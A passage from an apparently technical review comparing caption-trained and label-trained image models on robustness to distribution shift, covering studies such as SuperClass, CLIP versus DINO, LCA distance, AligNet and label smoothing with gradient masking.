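| Core, LAION and OpenImages (713,000) | 53.0% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 54.6% |
| Core and Flickr images from 1,000 categories (4.1 million) | 69.8% | 32.7% | 55.3% | 17.9% |

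In the first three rows, the label-trained models are more accurate under shift partly because their ordinary accuracy is higher. The change between the first two rows is more informative, since adding LAION images raised accuracy under shift by 10.0 points for the caption-trained model and 10.5 for the label-trained one but raised ordinary accuracy by only about 1 point for each. So the images improved robustness about equally under both kinds of supervision.

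Captions did have an advantage when most of the added images belonged to other categories. The CLIP-style model improved, while the classifier became much worse. In another test, Feuer and colleagues deleted every word from the ImageNet core's captions except those in category names or prompts. The CLIP-style model's ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4% to 47.6%, and its accuracy under shift from 21.7% to 17.7%.

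So the additional words helped, although in Fang and colleagues' experiment adding words to the category name did harm. The two results are compatible because Fang and colleagues gave every image its correct category name, whereas deleting words can leave a caption with nothing useful. If the caption of a drake picture contains only the words "lake", "water" and "bird", keeping them is better than having no words at all.

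The classifiers were also at a disadvantage because their labels, made by matching captions to category names, were not always correct. On ImageNet, this method gave the right label for about 89% of the images it labelled, and a classifier trained on such labels reached 71.4%. A classifier trained on the same number of correctly labelled images would presumably have done better, so CLIP's advantage on YFCC may partly reflect the classifiers' bad labels.

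### Caption words as classification targets

Labeling images by searching their captions for category names discards the rest of each caption. SuperClass, introduced in *Classification Done Right for Vision-Language Pre-Training* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), uses all the words but still has no text encoder. It treats each of the roughly 49,000 words and word fragments in CLIP's vocabulary as a category and trains the image encoder to predict which of them the caption contains.

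The target is a soft target spread over the caption's words. Rare words get more of its value, because they distinguish images better. If D is the number of image-text pairs and n_c is the number of captions that contain word c, then the weight and the target for each word in the caption are

w_c = log(D / (1 + n_c))

t_c = w_c / (sum of the weights of all the words in the caption)

Suppose a caption consists of "husky" and "dog", and that "husky" appears in one caption in 100,000 and "dog" in one in 100. Their weights are about 11.5 and 4.6, which normalize to targets of 0.71 and 0.29. As in a one-hot classifier, nothing in the output layer connects "husky" with "malamute". But photographs of both breeds teach the network to predict "dog", "sled" and "snow", so it can learn that the breeds are related from the words their captions share.

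Huang and colleagues trained SuperClass and CLIP on DataComp, using the same large vision transformer, batch size (about 16,000) and number of training examples (1.28 billion). Linear probes on ImageNet reached 82.6% for SuperClass and 81.9% for CLIP. SuperClass needed a text model for the zero-shot test, so the researchers trained one afterwards with the image encoder frozen. Its zero-shot accuracy was 73.6%, against 71.4% for CLIP. CLIP usually performs best with larger batches. With batches of about 90,000 and more training, its zero-shot accuracy was 79.0%, against 79.7% for SuperClass.

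Captions can therefore produce useful image embeddings without a text encoder, and even without word order, which SuperClass ignores. Huang and colleagues didn't test the models on shifted images, so their results don't show whether the text encoder affects robustness.

### When captions help on new tasks

Santurkar and colleagues asked whether captions produce embeddings that are more useful for new tasks. They compared CLIP with SimCLR, using the same ResNet-50 image encoder, images and random alterations for both. They then trained linear probes on 12 other datasets, which included aircraft, food and textures. Among models trained on COCO, average accuracy was 47.2% for a network trained on the labels, 56.0% for SimCLR, 57.5% for CLIP, and 61.3% for a CLIP model whose training switched among each image's five captions.

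On web data, captions helped only with enough examples. CLIP was worse than SimCLR when trained on fewer than about 200,000 images from Conceptual Captions, or 500,000 from YFCC. COCO's captions, whose writers were told to describe the important parts of each picture, helped with more than about 50,000 images.

The quality of the text explains much of this difference. With 100,000 YFCC images, CLIP averaged 34.7% and SimCLR 55.5%. Replacing the Flickr texts with captions from BLIP, a captioning model, raised CLIP's average to 54.8% on the same images. With ten BLIP captions per image, it reached 59.1%.

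Fang and colleagues' first experiment may have used too few images for Flickr captions to help. ImageNet-Captions has 463,622 images with Flickr texts, slightly fewer than the number at which Flickr texts began to help in Santurkar and colleagues' tests. The comparison is rough, since ImageNet-Captions includes tags and nearly all its texts contain the category name.

Better transfer to new tasks doesn't imply robustness to distribution shift. A linear probe for aircraft is trained on labelled photographs of aircraft, so high accuracy shows that the embeddings contain information about aircraft. In a test of distribution shift, a classifier trained on photographs of huskies has to recognise a drawing of a husky without training on any labelled drawings. The embeddings might separate breeds well within photographs and within drawings, yet place the drawn husky nearer to photographed malamutes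 than to photographed huskies. A probe trained on drawings would then classify the drawing correctly, but a classifier trained on photographs would not. Average transfer accuracy also doesn't measure effective robustness, because it isn't compared with a trend.

### CLIP and DINO on ten million images

*Data or Language Supervision* trained CLIP and DINO from scratch on the same 10 million DataComp images, with the same vision transformer and 20 passes through the data. CLIP also received the captions. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on the two models.

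| Test set | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 82.8% | 86.0% |
| Flowers | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |

CLIP's accuracy fell 12.8 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, and DINO's fell 12.9. On CIFAR-10.1, a shifted test set for CIFAR-10, CLIP lost slightly more accuracy than DINO. Captions did not improve robustness in these tests, but they made a large difference in recognizing car models and bird species. People often name a car's exact model in a caption, even though different models can look nearly the same.

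DINO uses no labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether one-hot targets make a model less robust. It also covers only mild shifts, with no sketches or unusual backgrounds. Each linear probe was trained on labelled images, and according to Xue and colleagues' theory, such training removes much of CLIP's advantage.

The researchers also looked for pairs of images that were similar in one model (a cosine above 0.8) but not in the other (below 0.5). Pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to show the same kind of object or contain the same writing, even when they differed in style, while those similar only in DINO tended to have similar colours and styles. We would expect this if captions connect images by what people say about them.

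Two further measurements gave weaker support. For pictures that each showed a different letter or digit, the average cosine between images was 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separated the characters more. For patterns such as grids and dots, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.497 in CLIP and 0.478 in DINO. Cosines from two models aren't on a common scale, and separating characters doesn't show that a model places related categories, such as huskies and malamutes, near each other. The examples make it plausible that captions organise embeddings by meaning, but if they do, this brought no gain on either shifted test set.

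### Billions of images

Ten million images is small by current standards. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINOv2, a later version of DINO, on the same 2 billion images from MetaCLIP's collection. Their models had 1 to 7 billion parameters. For most tests, they connected each frozen image encoder to a language model, trained each combination the same way, and had it answer questions about pictures in 16 benchmarks.

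CLIP did better than DINOv2 among the smaller models, but it largely stopped improving above 3 billion parameters. DINOv2 kept improving, and its average score was higher than CLIP's from 5 billion parameters up. After training on 8 billion examples, it also caught up on questions about charts and writing. In the experiment with 10 million images, CLIP had led DINO by 7.5 points on questions about writing in pictures. Fan and colleagues found that training on a larger share of images containing writing especially improved this ability, so a model can apparently learn it from pictures alone.

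DINOv2 also beat MetaCLIP's own CLIP models by a wide margin on standard tasks such as ImageNet classification with a linear probe. Varied training images were essential. When Fan and colleagues trained DINOv2 on ImageNet instead, it did worse on every measure and didn't improve with model size.

This seems to contradict Santurkar and colleagues, who found that SimCLR gained little from more images and concluded that adding captions can help more than adding any number of images. But they used a ResNet-50 and at most 2 million images, while Fan and colleagues used a newer method, far larger networks and a thousand times as many images. Santurkar and colleagues probably saw little gain because of SimCLR or the size of their network, not because the model learned without language.

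Language still had some influence on the image-only models, because MetaCLIP's images were chosen using their captions to make a balanced collection. The experiment weakens the case that captions are necessary for good embeddings. However, it tested the models on answering questions and classifying ordinary photographs, which doesn't measure effective robustness, so it doesn't show how the two kinds of model compare on sketches or unusual backgrounds.

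### Rare categories

Web collections contain far more pictures of some categories than of others. Among the YFCC images that Fang and colleagues labelled by text matching, one category had 280,351 images and another had one. Their classifier's accuracy rose from 15.0% to 32.1% when they sampled all categories equally during training. Such imbalance affects CLIP less, and Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*. They use "robust" to mean that a category's accuracy depends little on how many training images it has, not that accuracy holds up under distribution shift.

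On ImageNet-Captions, ordinary classifiers' predictions favoured common categories more than CLIP models' predictions did. Training on more descriptive text made CLIP less biased and more accurate. But CLIP was less biased than the classifiers even when its captions contained only category names, so language couldn't fully explain the difference.

Wen and colleagues traced this remaining difference to the batch. An ordinary classifier compares every image with all 1,000 categories, while CLIP compares it only with the captions in the batch. A batch of 1,024 from ImageNet-Captions contains about 600 categories, so an image from a rare category competes with fewer of the common ones. When they made an ordinary classifier choose from a random subset of categories at each training step, its bias fell to about the level of the CLIP model trained on category names. Subsets of around 100 categories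 worked best.

Relations between words mattered in a more extreme test, in which Wen and colleagues removed all the training images of some categories. A CLIP model trained from scratch failed on these categories, but one with OpenAI's frozen text encoder recognised many of them. An ordinary classifier did nearly as well as the second model when the researchers fixed its output weights to CLIP's text embeddings of the category names and had it choose from random subsets of categories. Fixing the weights alone improved it very little.

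An ordinary classifier couldn't tell apart categories that had no training images, because their weight vectors collapsed together. CLIP's text embeddings kept these categories separate and related to the others. Language can therefore help a model recognise a malamute when it has seen only huskies and other dogs. This result doesn't show whether language also helps the model recognise a drawing of a husky.

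### Why theory and experiment seem to disagree

Xue and colleagues proved that detailed captions can make a model more robust than one-hot labels do, but the direct comparisons found little or no such benefit. The experiments departed from the theorems' assumptions in several ways, so the theorems could still be right.

The theory addresses a different kind of shift from the one in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. It concerns features that often appear with a category and can mislead a model, such as grass behind cows, whereas these datasets change how the pictures look. The data-pruning studies suggest that a model needs to have seen drawings to do well on them, and captions that describe details such as a cow's spots don't add drawings to a training set that lacks them.

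ObjectNet, with its random backgrounds, is closer to the setting the theory describes, and Fang and colleagues' results were also most favorable to captions on this test. Captions had an advantage on ObjectNet with smaller training sets too. A CLIP model trained on half of ImageNet-Captions scored 18.9% on ImageNet and 5.7% on ObjectNet, while a classifier with a higher ImageNet accuracy, 22.8%, scored only 4.4% on ObjectNet. A CLIP model trained on captions with only the category name scored 13.9% on ObjectNet, below the ordinary classifier's 15.7%. The theory predicts both results, because under it the benefit comes from the detail in the captions.

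This is weak evidence, however, because the advantage is only about two points, and differences in the training procedure can cause a gap that large. The advantage also disappeared in a run that combined captions, category names and stronger alterations of the images. That model scored 42.1% on ImageNet and 10.8% on ObjectNet, while a classifier trained without the stronger alterations scored 41.2% and 11.2%.

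Caption quality is a second possible explanation, since many Flickr texts lack the detail that the theory requires. Santurkar and colleagues' experiment with BLIP shows that better descriptions can improve embeddings considerably, but it measured transfer rather than robustness. In the only direct test of robustness, Feuer and colleagues added BLIP's descriptions to the titles in their ImageNet core, and neither accuracy nor robustness changed. On OpenImages, where the original texts were poorer, a combination of human and machine descriptions did improve the model. BLIP's descriptions may also omit the differences within a category that matter in the theory.

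Scale is harder to rule out, because the CLIP models that learned from the Flickr texts alone recognised less than 40% of ImageNet photographs. Models that weak may not have learned enough from their captions for the detail to matter. The experiments with YFCC, DataComp and MetaCLIP were larger, but none compared captions with accurate one-hot labels on the same images. That test would need millions of images with both human labels and detailed captions. CaptionNet comes closest in accuracy, but the experiments in which its label-trained models did well covered only 100 categories and used under a million images.

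Researchers can also add language to a labelled dataset without collecting a caption for each image. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a network a description of each category alongside the one-hot labels. Accuracy rose from 10.6% to 15.0% on ImageNet-R and from 58.7% to 65.6% on ordinary images from the training collection. Without a trend line relating the two accuracies, these figures can't show whether the network became more robust or just better at recognising objects.

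## Category relations in trained models and accuracy under shift

If the conjecture is right, CLIP should represent relations between categories better than label-trained models do, and the models that represent them better should be more accurate under distribution shift.

### Hierarchy in CLIP's embeddings

Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, compared CLIP's embeddings with the WordNet tree. They represented each ImageNet category, and each broader group such as "dog", by the average embedding of its photographs. In a perfect hierarchy, "dog" is closer to every breed than to any concept outside the group, excluding ancestors such as "mammal". A violation is an outside concept at least as close to "dog" as the least similar breed, after an adjustment for outliers. The table gives the average percentage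 of outside concepts that are violations, first with the real tree, then with a shuffled one.

| Image representation | Real tree | Shuffled tree |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained CLIP image encoder | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| Trained CLIP image encoder | 3.0% | 32.9% |

CLIP's image embeddings follow the tree closely, but part of the hierarchy is already present in the pixels. The text embeddings acquire it only through training. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to how people write captions. A photograph of a labrador may be captioned with "labrador", "dog" or "animal", so the word "dog" accompanies photographs of many breeds. Training then pulls the word's embedding towards the average of those photographs' embeddings.

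They prove a version of this for a simplified model with fixed image embeddings. After training, the text embeddings violate the hierarchy no more often than the image embeddings violate or nearly violate it. In this account the relations pass from images to text, whereas the conjecture is that language supplies them. Captions still matter because they name things at several levels of the hierarchy, while a one-hot label names only one. But the measurements cover only CLIP and similar models, so they don't show that a label-trained network follows the hierarchy less closely.

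In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) built category trees from the embeddings of 13 image-text models by repeatedly merging the most similar categories. One tree, from SigLIP's image embeddings, grouped birds with deer. They then compared the trees with three ontologies, which are human-made systems of concepts. Trees from text embeddings matched the ontologies slightly better than trees from image embeddings, by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

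Higher zero-shot accuracy was correlated with less plausible trees, at about −0.2 to −0.45 depending on the ontology. Text embeddings gave both lower accuracy and more plausible trees, so mixing the two kinds of embedding could produce a negative correlation by itself. The correlation therefore may not count against the idea that good models organise categories as people do. When Schwalbe and colleagues compared whole models, accuracy was a poor predictor of plausibility in either direction.

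CLIP's embeddings also partly reflect which concepts are broader. *Global and Local Entailment Learning for Natural World Imagery* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.737 between the order of biological ranks in CLIP's embeddings and their true order, measured on photographs of plants and animals. Training on the hierarchy itself raised the correlation by at least 0.168 over CLIP and the other baseline models.

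### Agreement with human judgements

Researchers have also tested label-trained models against people's judgements of similarity. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, showed 473 participants sets of three ImageNet photographs and asked which was the odd one out. Some sets showed three different categories, some showed one category three times, and some had two pictures of one category and one of another. A model's odd one out is the image left after pairing the two with the most similar embeddings. The table shows how often each model agreed with the majority of participants. Guessing would give 33.3%.

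| Model | Learned from | Three categories | One category | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 46.5% | 50.0% | 91.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | Image-text pairs | 46.9% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
| CapPa ViT-B | Writing captions | 43.0% | 49.4% | 70.4% |
| DINO ViT-B | ImageNet images alone | 52.4% | 62.9% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | Images alone | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
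| Agreement among people | | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

The sets with three categories are the most relevant to the conjecture because they test whether a model places dogs nearer to fish than to lorries. The label-trained ViT-B was barely better than chance on them, and SigLIP did much better. But the label-trained ResNet-50 did about as well as SigLIP, so training on one-hot labels doesn't necessarily lead to ViT-B's poor result.

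DINO and the label-trained ViT-B are more closely matched, since both are vision transformers that learned from ImageNet photographs. DINO agreed with people far more often when all three categories differed. Training on labels may therefore have made ViT-B lose relations it could have learned from the pixels, as neural collapse would predict. DINO also beat both models that learned from captions, though it used no text, so language is evidently not necessary for this kind of agreement.

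An earlier study, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), separated the effect of text from that of varied data. It used 1.46 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 kinds of object. People disagree with each other, so no model could match more than about 67.2% of the judgements. The researchers tested each model's raw embeddings, then used some of the judgements to learn a linear transformation of them and tested it on other objects.

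| Model | Raw embeddings | After the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 51.0% | 56.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G, labels on 3 billion images | 53.9% | 61.2% |

CLIP's raw embeddings agreed with people less often than the ImageNet classifier's. The transformation reversed the order, so CLIP's embeddings contain more of the information that people use but weight it differently. The third model was trained without captions on Google's JFT-3B collection, which has labels from about 30,000 categories, and it matched CLIP. CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models on this test therefore probably comes from the variety of its training data, which can also benefit models trained on labels.

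Bigger or more accurate networks didn't do better. Across all the models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the agreement of the raw embeddings was only 0.10. The training data and objective mattered much more than the network's size or design.

### Conflicting answers at coarse and fine levels

A model can place related categories near each other and still give contradictory answers about them. For example, CLIP could label a photo of a husky pulling a sled "husky" when the options are "husky", "malamute" and "lorry", but "vehicle" when the options are "dog" and "vehicle", because it compares the image with each list separately.

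*Beyond Flat Labels* (2026) describes models that learn from images of living things and their names, and whose predicted species may not belong to the predicted genus. It attributes these conflicts to contrastive objectives that treat the labels as a flat list. *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification* (2024) reports that CLIP got both the coarse and the fine category right for only about 50% of images in the Entity-13 dataset. For a picture of a monitor, CLIP correctly chose "equipment" as the coarse category but chose "miniskirt" as the fine one, apparently because it attended to different objects in the scene. CLIP also made the opposite error, getting the fine category right and the coarse one wrong, which was rare in H-CAST, a model designed to classify at both levels.

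*HGCLIP* (2023) goes further than the evidence when it concludes from similar examples that CLIP doesn't grasp how the levels are related. CLIP's embeddings follow the WordNet tree quite closely on average, though CLIP can still give wrong answers about many individual images. Schwalbe and colleagues found a large gap between average fit and accuracy on individual images when they classified images by descending a model's own tree, choosing the closer branch at each fork. Accuracy on ImageNet averaged 18%, against 67.5% when the models chose directly among the 1,000 categories. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, the figures were 82% and 86.6%. A single wrong turn near the top makes the correct answer unreachable, and a tree with 1,000 categories has many more forks.

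CLIP's loss may contribute to its trouble with broad categories. *CyCLIP* (2022) found that a variant of CLIP improved coarse classification much more than fine classification. The paper's tentative explanation is false negatives in the batch.

These studies don't show that CLIP is worse than a one-hot classifier, because an ImageNet classifier has no output for "dog". Researchers have to infer its coarse answer from its fine one, so the two can't conflict. A fairer comparison would take one prediction per image and measure how far wrong it is. In *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025), CLIP labeled a lakeshore as a fountain, a mistake of 13 steps on the paper's measure of severity, and a plate of takoyaki (octopus balls) as crab cakes, a mistake of only 4. CLIP labeled both images correctly when given more detailed descriptions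 of the categories.

### LCA distance

Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, used the severity of mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs to predict accuracy under distribution shift. For a true category y and a wrong prediction y′, they find the lowest common ancestor (LCA), which is the narrowest group in the category tree that contains both. Let p be the fraction of all categories that lie under a node. The node's information is

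I(node) = −log₂ p

and the LCA distance is

D(y′, y) = I(y) − I(lowest common ancestor of y and y′)

An example tree has eight categories. Four are animals: two dogs (husky and malamute) and two cats (tabby and Siamese). The other four are vehicles, including a lorry. Each category has p = 1/8, so its information is 3. The information is 2 for "dog", 1 for "animal" and 0 for the root.

| Prediction for a husky | Lowest common ancestor | LCA distance |
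|---|---|---|
| Malamute | Dog | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Tabby | Animal | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Lorry | Root | 3 − 0 = 3 |

The distance is the base-2 logarithm of the number of categories under the common ancestor, here 2, 4 or 8. A model's score is its average distance over only the images it gets wrong, so a model that mistakes half of all huskies for malamutes and makes no other errors scores 1, while a model whose only error is mistaking a single husky for a lorry scores 3.

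### Seventy-five models on one line

Shi, Gare and colleagues tested 36 models trained on ImageNet labels and 39 models, mostly versions of CLIP, trained on images and text. ResNet-50 and the CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder illustrate the pattern.

| Measure | ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| LCA distance on ImageNet | 6.54 | 6.33 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 73.3% | 57.9% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.0% | 51.1% |
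| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.1% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 1.8% | 21.8% |
| ObjectNet | 31.6% | 39.8% |

CLIP is much less accurate on ImageNet, but its mistakes there are slightly milder and it does better on four of the five shifted sets. The difference in LCA distance is small in practice, since a distance of 6.54 means a common ancestor with about 93 categories under it and 6.33 means one with about 80. Part of the large gap on ImageNet-A exists because that set was built from images ResNet-50 misclassified.

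Across all 75 models, Shi, Gare and colleagues measured how well a straight line predicts accuracy under shift, first from ImageNet accuracy and then from LCA distance. They used R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Shifted test | R² from ImageNet accuracy | R² from LCA distance |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.08 | 0.82 |
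| ImageNet-R | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 | 0.92 |

On the four larger shifts, LCA distance explains most of the variation in accuracy, and ImageNet accuracy explains little. On ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's, ImageNet accuracy explains more than LCA distance does. Shi, Gare and colleagues think ImageNet training inflates the label-trained models' accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2.

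They argue that milder mistakes are a sign of better features. A model that recognises ostriches by their long legs and necks will tend to confuse them with flamingos or cranes, while one that relies on the grass behind them may confuse them with lions. A drawing of an ostrich still has the legs and neck but may leave out the grass, so the first model should be more likely to recognise it.

In a simulation with four categories, one classifier learned from a feature that matched the category tree, and another learned from a feature that separated the categories better but ignored the tree. The second classifier made fewer errors on ordinary data, 14% against 33%. When the test data no longer contained its feature, its error rate rose to 75%, while the first classifier's barely changed, at 32%. This shows that relying on a feature that matches the tree can make a classifier more robust, but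 the simulation was designed so that this feature would survive the shift.

The opposite can happen in photographs. Huskies and malamutes both often appear on snow, so a model that relies on snow will confuse them. These mistakes will be mild by LCA distance, even though the model has learned to recognise a background.

### Correlations within each family

The 75 models fall into two families that differ in many ways, and a gap between two groups can produce a strong overall correlation. Shi, Gare and colleagues also report R² for each family separately.

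| Shifted test | Label-trained: accuracy | Label-trained: LCA | Language-supervised: accuracy | Language-supervised: LCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ObjectNet | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Within each family, ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy under shift about as well as LCA distance does. The only clear exception is ImageNet-A among the language-supervised models. LCA distance and ImageNet accuracy are also closely related within each family. One explains 97% of the variation in the other among label-trained models and 94% among language-supervised ones, but only 17% when the two families are combined. So almost all the extra predictive power of LCA distance comes from the difference between the families.

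Still, the result isn't trivial. On ObjectNet, one line based on LCA distance fits all 75 models about as well as separate lines fit each family. Family membership alone couldn't produce this fit because it doesn't capture differences within families. But any measure that follows accuracy within each family and gives the language-supervised models a suitable advantage would produce a similar line, even if it had nothing to do with relations between categories.

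The families also differ in their training images. All 36 label-trained models learned from ImageNet, while the others learned mainly from web collections, whose variety could produce both milder mistakes and higher accuracy on sketches. The study included no classifier trained on labels for billions of varied images, such as the JFT-3B model. Such a classifier would have helped separate the effects of language and data. The models counted in the study are also not all independent, because several are OpenAI's CLIP models loaded through different software and others are successive versions from the same training run.

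The problem may come from ImageNet accuracy itself, which underrates models trained on other collections. Training on ImageNet photographs may raise a model's accuracy on them without making its remaining mistakes much milder. If so, LCA distance might avoid this bias, as Shi, Carlini and colleagues' second reference test does. LCA distance would then be a fairer measure of general ability, and the correlation would provide no evidence that category relations cause robustness.

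Another problem is that the score covers only mistakes, and CLIP makes more of them. It is wrong on 42.1% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 26.7% for ResNet-50. If correct answers counted as 0, the average distance would be 1.75 for ResNet-50 and 2.66 for CLIP, so CLIP would look worse. CLIP could make all of ResNet-50's mistakes, including the severe ones, and still get its lower score if its additional mistakes were slightly milder, with an average distance of 5.96. Within each family, models that make more mistakes usually make worse ones, which counts against this explanation. Comparing the two models on photographs that both get wrong would be a better test.

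When Shi, Gare and colleagues replaced WordNet with 75 trees, each made by clustering one model's average embedding for every category, LCA distance still correlated with accuracy under shift, though usually less strongly. The correlation averaged 0.77 on ImageNet-Sketch, against 0.90 with WordNet, and 0.93 on ObjectNet, against 0.96. Nearly half of these trees came from label-trained models, so those models must have kept a good deal of information about which categories are related.

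### Adding relations to a trained model

Changing a model's category relations is a more direct test than comparing different models. Shi, Gare and colleagues did this with soft labels and with prompts. In the prompts, they replaced names such as "dalmatian" with "dalmatian, which is a type of dog, which is a type of animal". A CLIP model's accuracy rose from 58.9% to 62.6% on ImageNet, from 37.9% to 41.9% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 66.7% to 68.5% on ImageNet-R. When the prompts named the wrong parent groups, accuracy fell on every test set, so the gain came from correct relations and not from longer prompts. But accuracy rose about as much on ordinary photographs as on the shifted images, which suggests that the prompts improved the classifier generally rather than making it more robust.

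Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues changed the image embeddings themselves, using a method they call AligNet.

1. They took a large SigLIP model and learned a linear transformation that made its embeddings match human odd-one-out choices.
2. They clustered ImageNet photographs by their transformed embeddings, drew sets of three from the clusters, and used the embeddings to estimate how likely each image was to be the odd one out.
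3. They fine-tuned other models to reproduce these probabilities.

Agreement with people on sets of three different categories rose from 36.1% to 67.7% for ViT-B and from 46.9% to 68.5% for the smaller SigLIP model. Without the human judgements in the first step, agreement rose only to 56.2% and 51.7%, respectively. Much of the improvement therefore came from those judgements, though ViT-B also gained a lot from copying SigLIP.

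The fine-tuned models were also more accurate under distribution shift. Accuracy rose on all four BREEDS benchmarks, where a model learns from some members of a broad category, such as certain breeds of dog, and is tested on others. On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

This is better evidence for the conjecture than the correlations, because the researchers changed the relations within each model. But the large SigLIP model was trained on a huge web dataset, and its student models could have learned other useful features from it. Higher accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean higher effective robustness. Models trained on labels, on captions and on images alone all improved, so the benefit wasn't specific to one kind of supervision. If category relations do make models more robust, ordinary captions don't supply all the relations that would help.

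## Experiments that change only the training targets

AligNet changed the category relations inside trained models, but it also let those models copy a larger model. A cleaner test keeps the images and network the same and replaces only the one-hot targets. To show that relations between categories matter, the test also needs to compare targets that encode those relations with equally elaborate targets that don't. Few of the experiments make this comparison.

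### Label smoothing

Label smoothing, which spreads a share α of the target value evenly over all K categories, gives the least informative soft target:

t(correct) = 1 − α + α/K

t(each wrong category) = α/K

With α = 0.1 and ten categories, the target is 0.91 for the correct category and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct category's score is higher than every other score by log 91, or about 4.5. With a one-hot target, the loss would keep falling as this gap grew.

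The smoothed loss is also lowest when the model gives malamute and lorry the same probability for a photograph of a husky, so smoothing slightly discourages the model from representing how categories are related. If smoothing makes a model harder to attack, it must do so for a reason other than better representing these relations.

*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) reported such a benefit, at least against attacks that follow gradients, and explained it with a linear approximation. Suppose the correct category y leads category k by z_y − z_k. A change of at most ε per pixel value can reduce this lead by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the two scores' gradients. The attack therefore succeeds when

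ε ≥ (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_k‖₁

The paper argues that smoothing shrinks the difference between the gradients, so an attacker needs a larger budget. But smoothing also brings the scores closer together, which shrinks the top score's lead. Dividing every score by ten would make both the gradient difference and the lead ten times smaller and leave the required budget unchanged. A smaller gradient difference is evidence of robustness only if the lead shrinks by a smaller factor.

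*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that label smoothing defeated most gradient-based attacks. The smoothed models had higher robust accuracy than most accepted defences, without adversarial training. Further tests found ways to break these models, and the paper concluded that smoothing doesn't provide stable robustness.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients no longer lead an attack to adversarial examples that still exist. The attack fails and the measured robust accuracy rises, but an attacker who searches in another way can still fool the model.

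Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 100 shows how this can happen. Every prediction stays the same, for altered images as well as ordinary ones, so the classifier is exactly as robust as before. But if the correct category led by 2, it now leads by 200, and softmax gives the wrong categories probabilities too small for the 32-bit numbers that most software uses. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow.

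Soft targets can cause subtler versions of this problem. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately built a misleading defence. It combined label smoothing with adversarial training that used a weak, one-step attack starting from larger random changes. The model did better against standard iterative attacks and kept high accuracy on ordinary images, but the paper attributes much of this apparent robustness to masking.

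The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence. It might use a different loss or avoid gradients altogether. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) showed that the choice of loss alone can matter a great deal. The paper introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that has become a standard test, and ran it on published defences. A gradient attack with the usual cross-entropy loss found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in 21 of 49 cases, while a similar attack with a loss designed to resist masking did so in 45. AutoAttack also includes Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

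Even AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, can miss gradient masking. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), classifiers with an added front end withstood all of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. Gradient-free attacks could break them, but combining several such classifiers into a randomised ensemble easily defeated the gradient-free attacks too. High accuracy under AutoAttack is better evidence of robustness than high accuracy under projected gradient descent, but it doesn't prove that a model is robust.

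### Spoken labels and random matrices

Chen and colleagues replaced each category label with a spectrogram of the category's name, spoken once by a speech program. Each spectrogram had 64 by 64 values. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, to output the right spectrogram for each image. The predicted category was the one whose spectrogram was closest to the network's output.

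They repeated this with several targets that have no meaning, including spectrograms with their 64 slices shuffled, sums of ten randomly placed bell-shaped patches, and matrices filled with a single number. The table gives their largest ResNet's accuracy on unaltered images and the average entropy of a CIFAR-10 target, which measures how varied its numbers are.

| Target | Entropy (bits) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
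|---|---|---|---|
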